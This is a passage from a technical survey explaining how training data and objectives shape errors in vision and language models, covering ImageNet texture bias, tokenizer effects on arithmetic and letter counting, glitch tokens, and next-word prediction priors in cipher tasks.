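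The researchers then varied the share of women among people with eye bags in the new training data. This share was originally 20% in both the training and test pictures. When they fine-tuned MoCo, a network pretrained without labels, on 1,024 of the original pictures, it scored 0.88 on a measure of accuracy where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but its false-positive rate was 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. Raising women's share in training to 30% cut this gap to 27 points with no loss of accuracy, and raising it to 40% cut the gap to 5 points but lowered the accuracy score to 0.85.

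Changing the proportions this way requires new photographs. Reweighting the existing ones reduced the gap less, from 45 points to 34 and then to 17. With only 128 training pictures, the researchers had to change the proportions more. Part of the original gap probably came from the new task's training data, which linked eye bags to men, so although the experiment shows that better data can nearly cancel the total bias, it doesn't show how much of that bias the network had inherited.

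A similar change to the fine-tuning data helped with objects that are poorly represented in ImageNet. Most ImageNet photographs come from richer regions, while the Dollar Street dataset contains photographs of household objects from around the world. After fine-tuning on 128 images, 10% of them from Dollar Street, a network pretrained on ImageNet had the right answer for Dollar Street images among its top five guesses only 8.4% of the time. A network pretrained on a more geographically varied collection reached 13.1% with the same fine-tuning. Doubling the Dollar Street share, which added about 13 Dollar Street images, raised the ImageNet network's score to 21.7%.

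Wang and Russakovsky attribute their disagreement with Salman and colleagues to the latter's frozen layers. That explanation fits the evenly spread squares, where the bias survived only in the frozen network. It doesn't fit the cases where the new pictures lacked the cue altogether, because the bias then also survived full fine-tuning. Wang and Russakovsky's data always included both men and women, so the network could learn when gender was misleading.

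The CelebA age experiment is harder to reconcile with the eye-bag result. Salman and colleagues retrained every layer on 10,000 faces with equal numbers of old and young men and women, more than twice the number of pictures needed to erase the eye-bag difference. The results may differ because Salman and colleagues' old and new tasks were the same. Their network already judged age partly by gender, which gave many correct answers, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's had learned to recognize gender but not to use it for the new task. Neither team tested this explanation.

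To correct the data, engineers also have to know what to correct. They can count the men and women in a set of faces, but would have little reason to add yellow circles to pictures of aircraft.

### The dispute over texture

The preference for texture over shape is the best-known bias attributed to ImageNet networks. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) measured it with a cue-conflict test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images like the knife with an elephant's skin. People and networks sorted these images into 16 categories. The score is the percentage of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture.

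Geirhos and colleagues showed people and image classifiers pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 22.1%, and three other convolutional networks between 17.2% and 42.9%. To find out whether the architecture was responsible, the researchers repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. After training on these pictures, ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time, and they concluded that the bias toward texture was "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data".

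That network had started from ordinary ImageNet weights, so the experiment also shows new data overriding an old preference. Few fine-tuning sets are nearly as strong as this one, however. It was a full-size version of ImageNet in which texture was uninformative in every picture, and the researchers went through it 60 times.

Hermann and colleagues tested the architecture's effect more directly by training networks from scratch on images with conflicting cues. One set showed large letters made of small copies of a different letter. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet, an early convolutional network, needed fewer examples to learn the large letter. Convolution therefore doesn't prevent a network from learning shape, and in this case it didn't make shape harder to learn.

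They also considered whether ImageNet's labels caused the reliance on texture, since telling apart many similarly shaped dogs may require attention to fur. Networks trained without those labels gave mixed results. Training ResNet-50 to detect how far a picture had been rotated raised its shape score from 21.9% to 32.3%, but another label-free task lowered it to 14.4%. The best label-free method reached 37.0%, but ordinary training with labels reached 40.4% with the same random changes to the pictures. This agrees with the larger effect of cropping and color distortion described earlier.

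Networks that seldom used shape still contained information about it. Using the output of ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, a simple classifier could identify the shape in a cue-conflict image 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9% of the time. In AlexNet, shape was easier to recover than texture, but some of the shape information was lost in the layers that produce the final answer. Replacing those layers may therefore restore some use of shape.

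In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original finding. They point out that the repainted images spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which favors texture in a network that adds up local evidence from the whole picture. The textures also contain color and fragments of outline. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

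Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut pictures into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, or used a 6×6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They smoothed away texture with a filter that keeps edges and removed color by converting pictures to grayscale. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. ViT is a vision transformer, which uses self-attention instead of convolution. The CLIP model has the same basic design but learned from captioned images.

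| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The researchers conclude that older convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so training must account for most of the difference between them. But some networks with modern training, including EfficientNet, kept only about a quarter of their accuracy when local shape was disrupted, so architecture may matter too.

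The comparison between shape and texture is less secure than the table suggests, because the alterations were not equally strong. By the researchers' own measurements, a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one used left about half of the texture, while shuffling on the 6×6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape. Some of the disagreement is also about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues include a surface covered in many small bottles, even though each bottle has a shape. Both teams' results are consistent with older networks depending heavily on small-scale patterns, and both found that different training greatly reduces this dependence.

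### How newer vision models score

Most networks still score far below people on the original cue-conflict test. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) put the typical range at 20% to 40% in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. They raised ResNet-50's score from 34% to 90% by starting its training with blurred, low-contrast, washed-out pictures and gradually improving them, roughly as a child's eyesight develops. A milder version of this training raised the score to 70% and ordinary accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%. Most of the benefit came from the changes in contrast.

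Other methods have also moved models towards shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models, which learn to model the images themselves, rely on shape much more than conventional convolutional networks do. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds that standard vision networks still classify mostly by texture on a smaller cue-conflict set, but that adding language guidance during training shifts them markedly towards shape.

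Some of the low scores may be caused by the test itself. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that a model with 8% accuracy on shape and 2% on texture gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. They built a replacement from 6,000 images that isolate either shape or texture and are easier for people to recognize. The new test also considers how highly a model ranks the right answer among all its labels. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old test but 0.49 on the new one, where 0.5 means no preference. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DINOv2, a transformer pretrained without labels, both preferred shape on the new test.

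A model that prefers shape may still be poor at recognizing whole objects. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests this with pictures cut into 16 squares, which form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A model passes only if it names both objects, so recognizing the individual squares is not enough. The best of the 86 models tested, including versions of DINOv2 and the caption-trained SigLIP, approached human performance. One SigLIP model scored 77.8%, compared with 23.6% for a transformer trained on labels, although their ImageNet accuracies were within two points of each other. Training on repainted pictures, which greatly raises the cue-conflict score, made little or no difference on this test.

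Few of these experiments test whether a preference for texture carries over to a new task. Geirhos and colleagues reused their networks to locate objects in photographs. A network pretrained on both ordinary and repainted ImageNet images scored 75.1, compared with 70.7 for one pretrained only on ordinary images. But pretraining only on repainted images gave 70.6, so a strong preference for shape was not enough to produce the gain.

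Burgert and colleagues come closer to a proper control by including classifiers trained from scratch. Classifiers of everyday photographs depended on local shape even more without ImageNet pretraining than with it. Satellite-image classifiers trained from scratch depended heavily on texture, probably because fields and housing estates look like textures from above. The tennis-ball error disappeared without ImageNet pretraining, but these preferences remained, which suggests that the new task's images and training can produce them.

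## Tokenizers: a text-compression method reused for arithmetic and spelling

A language model's tokenizer cuts text into chunks called tokens, and the model receives a number for each token instead of the individual letters. Byte-pair encoding, the usual way of building a tokenizer, began as a method for compressing files.

### From smaller files to language models

Gage designed the algorithm in *A New Algorithm for Data Compression* (1994) to save disk space and speed up data transfers. A file is a string of bytes, and an English letter in plain text takes up one byte. The algorithm finds the most common pair of neighbouring bytes, replaces it everywhere with a byte that the file doesn't use, and repeats.

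Gage's example is the string ABABCABCD. The pair AB occurs three times, BC twice and every other pair once, so the algorithm replaces AB with X and gets XXCXCD. XC is then the most common pair, with two occurrences, and replacing it with Y gives XYYD. This reduces nine symbols to four, plus a table of replacements. Y now stands for ABC, which got its own symbol only because it was common.

In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted the algorithm for translation. Translation networks at the time typically had a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words and needed a separate dictionary for the rest. The new version merged characters instead of bytes, never across a word boundary, and kept the merged strings as a vocabulary for splitting new text. Merges learned from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" split the unseen word "lower"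 into "low" and "er". Such pieces suit translation because a translator can often handle a rare word part by part. In a sample of 100 rare German words, 56 were compounds and 21 were names. Compression was still part of the appeal, since shorter sequences take less computation to process.

*Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) reports that developers later adopted the method for language models, and that vocabularies grew from about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 to 262,000 in Gemma 3.

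Frequency is a poor basis for splitting numbers into tokens, because similar numbers can end up split differently. Suppose the text is "710 710 711". The pair 71 occurs three times, so it becomes a token first, followed by 710, which occurs twice. If merging stops there, 710 is one token but 711 is two, 71 and 1. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found that GPT-3's vocabulary had tokens for some three-digit numbers but not others, with no clear structure overall. As a result, its tokenizer split different four-digit numbers in different ways.

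### Grouping digits from the left

Several developers overrode the merges for digits. PaLM, Mistral and the first two generations of Llama used one token per digit. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and their tokenizer cut longer numbers into threes starting from the left. People who write thousands separators group digits from the right, and the difference matters in a sum such as 9999 + 1:

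- From the left: 999|9 + 1 = 100|00
- From the right: 9|999 + 1 = 10|000

When digits are grouped in threes from the right, the last token of a long number always holds the hundreds, tens and units. To compute 9999 + 1, with 9999 split into 9 and 999, adding 1 to 999 gives 000 and a carry, and adding the carry to 9 gives 10. When digits are grouped from the left, 9999 is split into 999 and 9, and 10000 into 100 and 00, so the first token represents 999 tens in the question but 100 hundreds in the answer. The extra digit in the answer shifts every boundary by one place, so its tokens no longer correspond to those of the question.

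Singh and Strouse measured the effect on 2023 versions of the two models. They gave the models 90 addition problems with seven- to nine-digit numbers, each preceded by eight worked examples. No token in the vocabulary combines digits with a comma, so writing 8,302,080 instead of 8302080 forced the tokenizer to group the digits from the right.

| Model | Correct, grouped from the left | Correct, grouped from the right |
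|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 | 84.4% | 98.9% |

Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs helped GPT-3.5 about as much as commas in the same positions, which suggests that commas didn't help simply because numbers in its training text often have them. Separators also lengthen the text, which gives a model more computation per problem. To test whether this explained the gain, Singh and Strouse tried adding spaces around the plus and equals signs, and putting separators between groups of digits counted from the left. Neither recovered the lost accuracy.

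In a larger set of 1,300 problems, grouping digits from the left cut GPT-3.5's accuracy to 8.25% when the answer had more digits than either number. Almost every wrong answer had the first three digits right and the fourth, which begins the second token, wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference. When the answer was as long as one of the numbers, the model got 844 of 900 problems right. Many of those 900 problems added numbers of unequal length, whose groups don't line up with each other either, so the errors seem to come mainly from the answer's groups not lining up with the question's.

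With digits grouped from the right, the model still made 25 errors on the 1,300 problems, and 24 of them were off by one in the last digit of a token. That digit depends on a carry from the next group, which the model has not yet written.

Because every comparison used the same weights, this is good evidence that the grouping of digits caused the errors. It is weaker evidence against byte-pair encoding itself, since OpenAI had imposed the groups of three by a separate rule. Singh and Strouse suspect that the rule was meant to improve compression, because longer tokens let a model process more numerical data in the same number of training steps. If so, the models inherited byte-pair encoding's goal of compression more than its merges.

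GPT-3.5 could also work around the problem by copying out the sum with commas before solving it. When worked examples showed it how to do this, it did nearly as well as when the commas were there from the start. Putting commas only in the answer helped less. The gap narrowed in a June 2023 version of GPT-4 but widened again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume was smaller. They take this as a sign that larger models are better at overriding the bias.

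### Learning letters indirectly

The network converts each token's number in the vocabulary into a vector, a list of values learned during training, as Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) explain in *Large Language Models*. If "berry" is a single token, neither its number nor its initial vector shows that the word has two r's. The model can learn this only from text that reveals it, such as a spelling lesson or a misspelling that the tokenizer cuts into different pieces. According to Schaeffer and Koyejo's review of earlier work, models learn how their tokens are spelled but fail at many tasks that involve manipulating the characters.

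Counting letters became the best-known example. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, used letter counting to check a setting that makes a model reason before it answers. They asked six models five questions, 100 times each with reasoning off and 100 times with it on high. Two questions were about "raspberry" and three were about invented words (for example, how many w's are in "waspbewwy"). Overall accuracy rose from 80.3% with reasoning off to 99.3% with it on high.

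| Model | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning high | Answers that spelled the word out, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 100% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6% | 96.0% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.6% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.0% | 100% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column largely explains the others. The two Claude models usually listed the letters in their visible answers even with reasoning off, so turning it on had nothing left to improve. The OpenAI models answered in one short sentence and gained the most when they could do the spelling in a hidden reasoning trace. Writing out the letters, like copying a sum with commas, breaks the input into smaller tokens before the model works on it.

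However, the test varied the reasoning and not the tokenizer, so it can't show how much of the original error came from tokens. Counting takes several steps, and writing them down might help even a model that received single letters. The scores with reasoning off were also very uneven. GPT-5.4 counted the s in "laspbelly" correctly 99 times out of 100 but never counted the w's in "waspbewwy" correctly, although neither invented word is likely to have its own token.

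### Glitch tokens

In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) reported that some tokens, including the one in their title, made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave erratically. GPT-4 had a similar problem. When told to repeat " davidjl", it wrote "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL", as the programmer Simon Willison recorded in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. The token may come from the username of someone who posted 163,477 times in a Reddit forum devoted to counting.

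A name repeated that often can get its own token through frequency alone. If the developers then train the model on text without that forum, the token stays in the vocabulary but hardly ever appears in training. Its vector gets little or no useful training, so the network receives something close to noise when a user types the name. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) defines glitch tokens as vocabulary entries that are nearly or completely absent from training.

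Land and Bartolo's survey of models includes a natural experiment. GPT-NeoX and Pythia were trained on the same data as their tokenizer, and each had only 10 to 14 confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo used the same tokenizer but different training data, and had 178. The models differ in other ways too, but the mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and OLMo's is the obvious explanation for such a large difference.

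Merging can also create dead tokens without any mismatch. Sennrich and colleagues had noticed that "safeguar" entered their vocabulary as a step towards "safeguard" and then never appeared on its own in the training text. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* proposes this origin for many of the GPT examples, such as " TheNitrome", which comes directly before " TheNitromeFan" in the vocabulary. But its counts show no occurrences of the full name either, which leftover merges can't explain.

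Undoing any merge that produces a piece the model hasn't learned is a simple fix for the leftovers, and Sennrich and colleagues suggested it at the time. Developers can address a mismatch by building the tokenizer from the text they will train the model on.

### How much of the blame survives

Schaeffer and Koyejo's experiments don't test any of these accusations, although their title suggests that some might be myths. The three myths in the paper concern the measures researchers use to compare tokenizers. The paper cites the effects on arithmetic, spelling and under-trained tokens as findings from earlier work.

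The experiments do show how much a tokenizer contributes by itself. The main measure is bits per byte, the number of bits a model and its tokenizer need to encode a text, divided by the text's length in bytes. Schaeffer and Koyejo calculated it for untrained models that give every token the same probability. If the tokenizer cuts text into blocks of equal length, the result is exactly 8. With a byte-pair vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens built from English web pages, it is 3.24 on similar pages. The models are untrained, so the whole saving comes from the tokenizer, which makes common strings more probable before training begins.

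Better compression only weakly predicts better arithmetic. Singh and Strouse had wanted to run a "gold experiment" that trained one architecture on one dataset with different ways of splitting numbers, but considered it too expensive for a university. Clara Meister's TokEval project has since come close, by training one 24-layer network with 85 tokenizers on the same documents in the same order. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared these models' bits per byte, where lower means better compression, with their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The correlation was −0.30, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. It was weaker on a grammar test and two programming tests.

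The scores are noisy, varying only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much between tokenizers as between repeated runs. Even so, Schaeffer and Koyejo report that Meister found a link between task accuracy and structural features of the tokenizers, including how they handle digits. This suggests that bad digit grouping is a problem beyond two OpenAI models, although a correlation across tokenizers is weaker evidence than Singh and Strouse's direct intervention.

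### Bytes as a remedy, and what remains hard

A model that reads raw bytes has no merged vocabulary, so it receives "raspberry" as nine separate letters and every number as single digits, and it can't have a token left over from somebody's username. Schaeffer and Koyejo's review describes byte-level models as more robust to noisy text. However, byte-level models are slower, because at about four bytes per token their input is four times as long, and the computation in ordinary self-attention grows with the square of the length. Newer designs pool bytes into segments to reduce this computation. Singh and Strouse expect these designs to have biases of their own, which seems likely, because any rule for pooling bytes again determines which characters the network processes together.

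Reasoning is the more common remedy, but it has drawbacks too. In the letter-counting test, the OpenAI and Google models typically used 65 to 284 hidden tokens to count the letters in one word, and GPT-5.4-mini still miscounted "waspbewwy" 19 times in 100.

Ni (2026) argues in *Numeracy in Large Language Models* that leading models still make basic number errors, such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9 and mishandling large sums, fractions and scientific notation. Many of the studies this survey draws on date from 2023 to 2025, so they probably overstate the problem for current models that reason at length or run code. Some of these errors also depend on how common an answer is in the training text rather than on tokenization.

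Some changes, such as writing numbers with the last digit first or marking each digit's position, greatly improve arithmetic in models trained from scratch. Ni points out that these changes often can't be applied to a model that has already learned from ordinary numbers. Researchers have found ways to move a trained model to a new tokenizer, but Ni finds that the most reliable repairs are fine-tuning on varied numerical examples and support while the model is answering, such as step-by-step working.

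## Next-word prediction: accuracy that depends on how common the answer is

A language model may decode a message correctly when the answer is an ordinary sentence but fail when it is an odd one, even with the same code. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) trace this pattern to the models' original training task, predicting the next word of internet text. Tokenization is a rival explanation, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both correctly spelled more than 99% of 1,000 single-token words.

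### Reasoning from the training problem

The method comes from biology and cognitive science. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds each year and must find them months later, so we would expect their spatial memory to be better than that of scrub jays, a related species that depends much less on buried food. Experiments confirm this. An old purpose can also cause problems in a new setting. The human spine evolved in animals that walked on four legs, and biologists have linked this to lower back pain.

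McCoy and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models. They consider the model's training task, its training data and what its architecture can compute, then look for uses that differ from the original problem. Ordinary testing can miss the resulting errors. For example, an engineer testing whether a model can decode a cipher would probably encode normal sentences, hardly any of which would be improbable.

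The researchers made three predictions about tasks with a single correct answer. Models should do better at tasks that are common in internet text than at equally complex rare ones, because they have had more examples to learn from. They should also do better when the correct output is probable text. The probability of the input should have less effect, because it matters mainly when the task requires knowledge about that particular input, such as a person's birthday. GPT-4 gave the right birthday for 99% of the public figures mentioned most often on web pages and 23% of those mentioned least.

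### Why a likely answer can beat the right one

The prediction about outputs is less obvious, since a task with one correct answer seems to leave no room for probability. A shift cipher shows how probability gets in. It moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, returning to "a" after "z". With a shift of 13, "owl" becomes "bjy":

- o is letter 15, and 15 + 13 = 28, which wraps round to 2, or b
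- w is letter 23, and 23 + 13 = 36, which wraps round to 10, or j
- l is letter 12, and 12 + 13 = 25, or y

Moving each letter of "bjy" back 13 places gives "owl". With a shift of 12, "owl" is encoded as "aix" instead, and the arithmetic is no harder. A short program that did this subtraction would be equally accurate for every word and every shift.

A text predictor has a different problem, which is to find the most probable output given the input. By Bayes' rule,

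P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right, the likelihood, measures how well a candidate answer accounts for the coded message. The second, the prior, is the probability of that answer as text, regardless of the message. In a cipher, the likelihood should be zero for every answer but the right one, so the prior would make no difference. But a network only estimates the likelihood from examples, and it rarely assigns any answer a probability of exactly zero.

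Suppose a coded sentence ends with "a bridge of their bjy". The correct last word is "owl", but "own" is much more common there, say 1,000 times as probable, and its code, "bja", differs from "bjy" by only one letter. Suppose also that the model gives "bjy" a likelihood of 0.9 if the word is "owl" and 0.01 if it is "own". Multiplying by the relative priors of 1 and 1,000 gives 0.9 for "owl" and 10 for "own", so the model puts about 92% of its probability on the wrong word. The evidence from the cipher favours "owl" by 90 to 1, but it would have to exceed 1,000 to 1 to outweigh the prior. GPT-4 made this mistake when decoding a sentence about building a bridge, turning "owl" into "own".

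### Tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

To vary the probability of the answer, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from the news site Global Voices. They replaced some of the words with improbable ones of the same length in both letters and tokens, then shuffled the words of these altered sentences to make a third, least probable set. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages with a shift of 13 when the answer was an original sentence and 13% when it was a shuffled one. The other tasks showed the same tendency to different degrees. (Pig Latin moves a word's opening consonants to its end and adds "-ay". For acronyms, the comparison is between common and rare words.)

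| Task given to GPT-4 | Correct, likely answer | Correct, unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 and 17% of the time when there were 29. A list of 30 is hardly easier to count than a list of 29, but the number 30 is more common in text.

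Input probability had weaker effects, as predicted. When GPT-4 encoded English in the cipher, its accuracy was 21% for likely sentences and 11% for shuffled ones. Input probability did not significantly affect its accuracy in reversing sentences, translating them into Pig Latin or forming acronyms.

The researchers tested the prediction about tasks by pairing common tasks with rare variants. In shift ciphers, a shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12, because people on forums use it to hide spoilers. Shifts of 1 and 3 are also fairly common, the first as a textbook example and the second because Julius Caesar used it. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with each of these three shifts and under 3% with any other. Its accuracy was 82% for a shift of 1, 76% for a shift of 3 and only 2% for a shift of 2. GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3 than with 13, even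 though 13 was by far the most common shift in the web text the researchers counted, possibly because OpenAI trained it on a different mix of documents.

GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order correctly, but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often. The difficulty of sorting backwards probably does not explain this gap, because GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending order (82%) and descending order (80%), and web text mentions those two orders about equally often.

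### Too little practice, or an inherited objective?

A model may do poorly on a rare task only because it had too little practice at it. This objection is largely right for the common and rare variants, and the original prediction relied on the same idea. A network trained on another objective would probably also learn a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12 if it saw 100 times as many examples of the former. The gap between the variants therefore reflects the training data and is weak evidence about next-word prediction in particular.

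The wrong answers are often more likely sentences than the right ones, which too little practice doesn't explain. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each of their ordinary sentences to a similarly spelled word that was grammatical but implausible. Both models restored the plausible word more often than they gave the correct one. GPT-4 turned "collaborate with otters" into "collaborate with others" and "a very beige responsibility" into "a very big responsibility". With a shift of 10, which it could barely decode, it translated a sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". A model that just hadn't learned the cipher could have produced misspellings or nonsense. By Bayes' rule, the less a model has learned about the cipher, the less its likelihood distinguishes between answers, and the more its answer depends on the prior.

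Accuracy at reversing a list fell from 97% to 53%, even though the task requires no knowledge of particular words. A subtler version of the objection, that the model had seen coded forms of common words more often, can't explain this drop.

Encoding and decoding with a shift of 13 are the same operation, because two shifts of 13 return each letter to its original place in the 26-letter alphabet. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and encoded only 21%. A preference for probable outputs would produce this difference, since decoding yields English and encoding yields gibberish. Internet text may also contain more examples of decoding, but GPT-4 showed a similar gap when reversing word order, which is also its own inverse. It was better at producing the normal sentence (97%) than the reversed one (86%).

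These tests did not include a model trained on the same text with a different objective, so the case for an inherited objective rests on the pattern of errors. That pattern is not unique to machines. McCoy and colleagues expect that people would often misread "owl" as "own" in the bridge sentence, but suspect that people could more easily ignore probability in tasks like forming acronyms.

Later work looked for the prior inside the network. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, studied the matrix that converts a language model's final internal state into a score for each possible next token. In the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia families, one direction in the space of internal states nearly reproduces how often each token occurs in a large text collection. This lets them write the model's prediction as

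P(token | context) ∝ P(token)^λ × L(token)

where P(token) is the token's overall frequency, L is the contribution of the context, and λ measures how much the model relies on frequency. In ordinary passages, λ starts high and falls as the context becomes more informative. It stays high if the words are shuffled. The direction is missing from Pythia's random starting weights and appears within a few thousand training steps, so it is a product of pretraining.

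Liu and colleagues then reduced λ to 65% of its normal value while a small Llama model solved school mathematics problems. The number of wrong answers fell by 14%, which raised accuracy from 87.7% to about 89.5%. Increasing λ made the model worse, as did changes of the same size in a random direction. In one problem about sharing cookies at a party, the unaltered model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and later left the host out of its count. With λ reduced, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma and counted the host correctly.

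This is closer to a causal test than any of the cipher experiments, but the benefit was small. All nine models tested improved at their best setting, though only two did so significantly. Single-token frequency is also a much cruder prior than the probability of a whole sentence, so λ may account for only part of the earlier results.

### Copying forwards and backwards

Further training can remove some of the unevenness that pretraining creates. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, tested Llama and Qwen models on strings of up to 50 letters and digits, spaced so that each character was its own token. The models were better at naming the character to the right of a given one than the character to its left, and better at copying a string forwards than backwards. Similarly, in a more practical task, Llama models listed a series of software changes almost perfectly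 in the order given, but less accurately in reverse.

A mathematical analysis of the transformer architecture predicts no difference between the two directions, which suggests that the difference comes from pretraining. The researchers found a likely mechanism in the network's attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier in the text. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it, which is often useful for predicting the next word. Anti-induction heads copy the token that came before it. Disabling the induction heads ruined forward copying but hardly affected backward copying, and disabling the anti-induction heads did the reverse.

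The team then fine-tuned GPT-2, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on each task separately, training it on inputs of up to 100 tokens and testing it on inputs of up to 200. Fine-tuning largely removed the difference between left and right, and fine-tuning for backward copying strengthened the anti-induction heads.

After fine-tuning, GPT-2 still made errors on the longer inputs when it had to copy strings with repeated tokens or find the neighbour of a repeated token's last occurrence. The theory predicts these failures for any transformer, whatever its pretraining. Pretraining had made one of them hard to see in the larger models, which copied short strings with repeats almost perfectly but became unreliable on passages of meaningless Latin about 500 tokens long. Almost all the errors in those passages began just after a token that had more than one possible successor. The evidence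 on fine-tuning comes from a single model, which is smaller than those that showed the original imbalance.

### A model trained to reason

If the training objective shapes a model's errors, a new objective should change them. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through problems in a hidden chain of thought before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran some of the earlier tests on a preview version of o1. The model did much better overall, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely.

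o1 did nearly as well on rare tasks as on common ones. It scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at forming them from the second letters, where GPT-4 had scored 3%. Scores this close to perfect can hide a difference in difficulty, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the ciphers had less likely answers, it did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12.

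OpenAI reveals how many tokens o1 uses in its hidden reasoning, which gives another measure of difficulty. On all four tasks that varied the answer's probability, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. It also used far more for a shift of 12 than for a shift of 13, and for second-letter than for first-letter acronyms, even where its accuracy was almost identical. For the other three pairs of tasks, it used about the same number for both variants.

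These results are consistent with a model trained both to predict text and to reason. OpenAI has not published the details, but o1 almost certainly learned to predict text before it learned to reason. Its reasoning is also text, so a preference for probable words can affect the intermediate steps. McCoy and colleagues cite *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) as evidence that this happens in other models that reason step by step. In Liu and colleagues' measurements, training for reasoning also weakened the prior. Of 13 models with further training in reasoning or mathematics, 12 had a significantly lower λ than the base model.

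### Models from 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have published a rerun of the full set of tests on models released in 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether o1's successors still show its gap between 92% and 47%. The original tasks may now be too easy to reveal it. In the letter-counting test by Halimeh and colleagues, newer models made almost no errors when they reasoned at length, which leaves little room for the probability of the answer to affect accuracy.

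Related cipher tests offer weak evidence about slightly older models. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o's best result with a shift of 12 was 36% on natural text and 20% on random text. *CipherBank* (2025) reports that models often got names wrong, as expected if they fill gaps with probable words, since context rarely determines a name.

Newer evidence comes from tests on rare programming languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models 80 programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of five obscure languages, even with the documentation available. GitHub has about 685,000 projects tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like plays. However, the inventors of the obscure languages made them awkward on purpose, so the experiment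 doesn't separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty.

Models did far better when they could run and correct their code freely. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) tested coding agents on four of the languages. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. Difficulty did not depend on rarity alone. A third model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved every problem in Whitespace, which has only 125 tagged projects, but 15% of the problems in Brainfuck.

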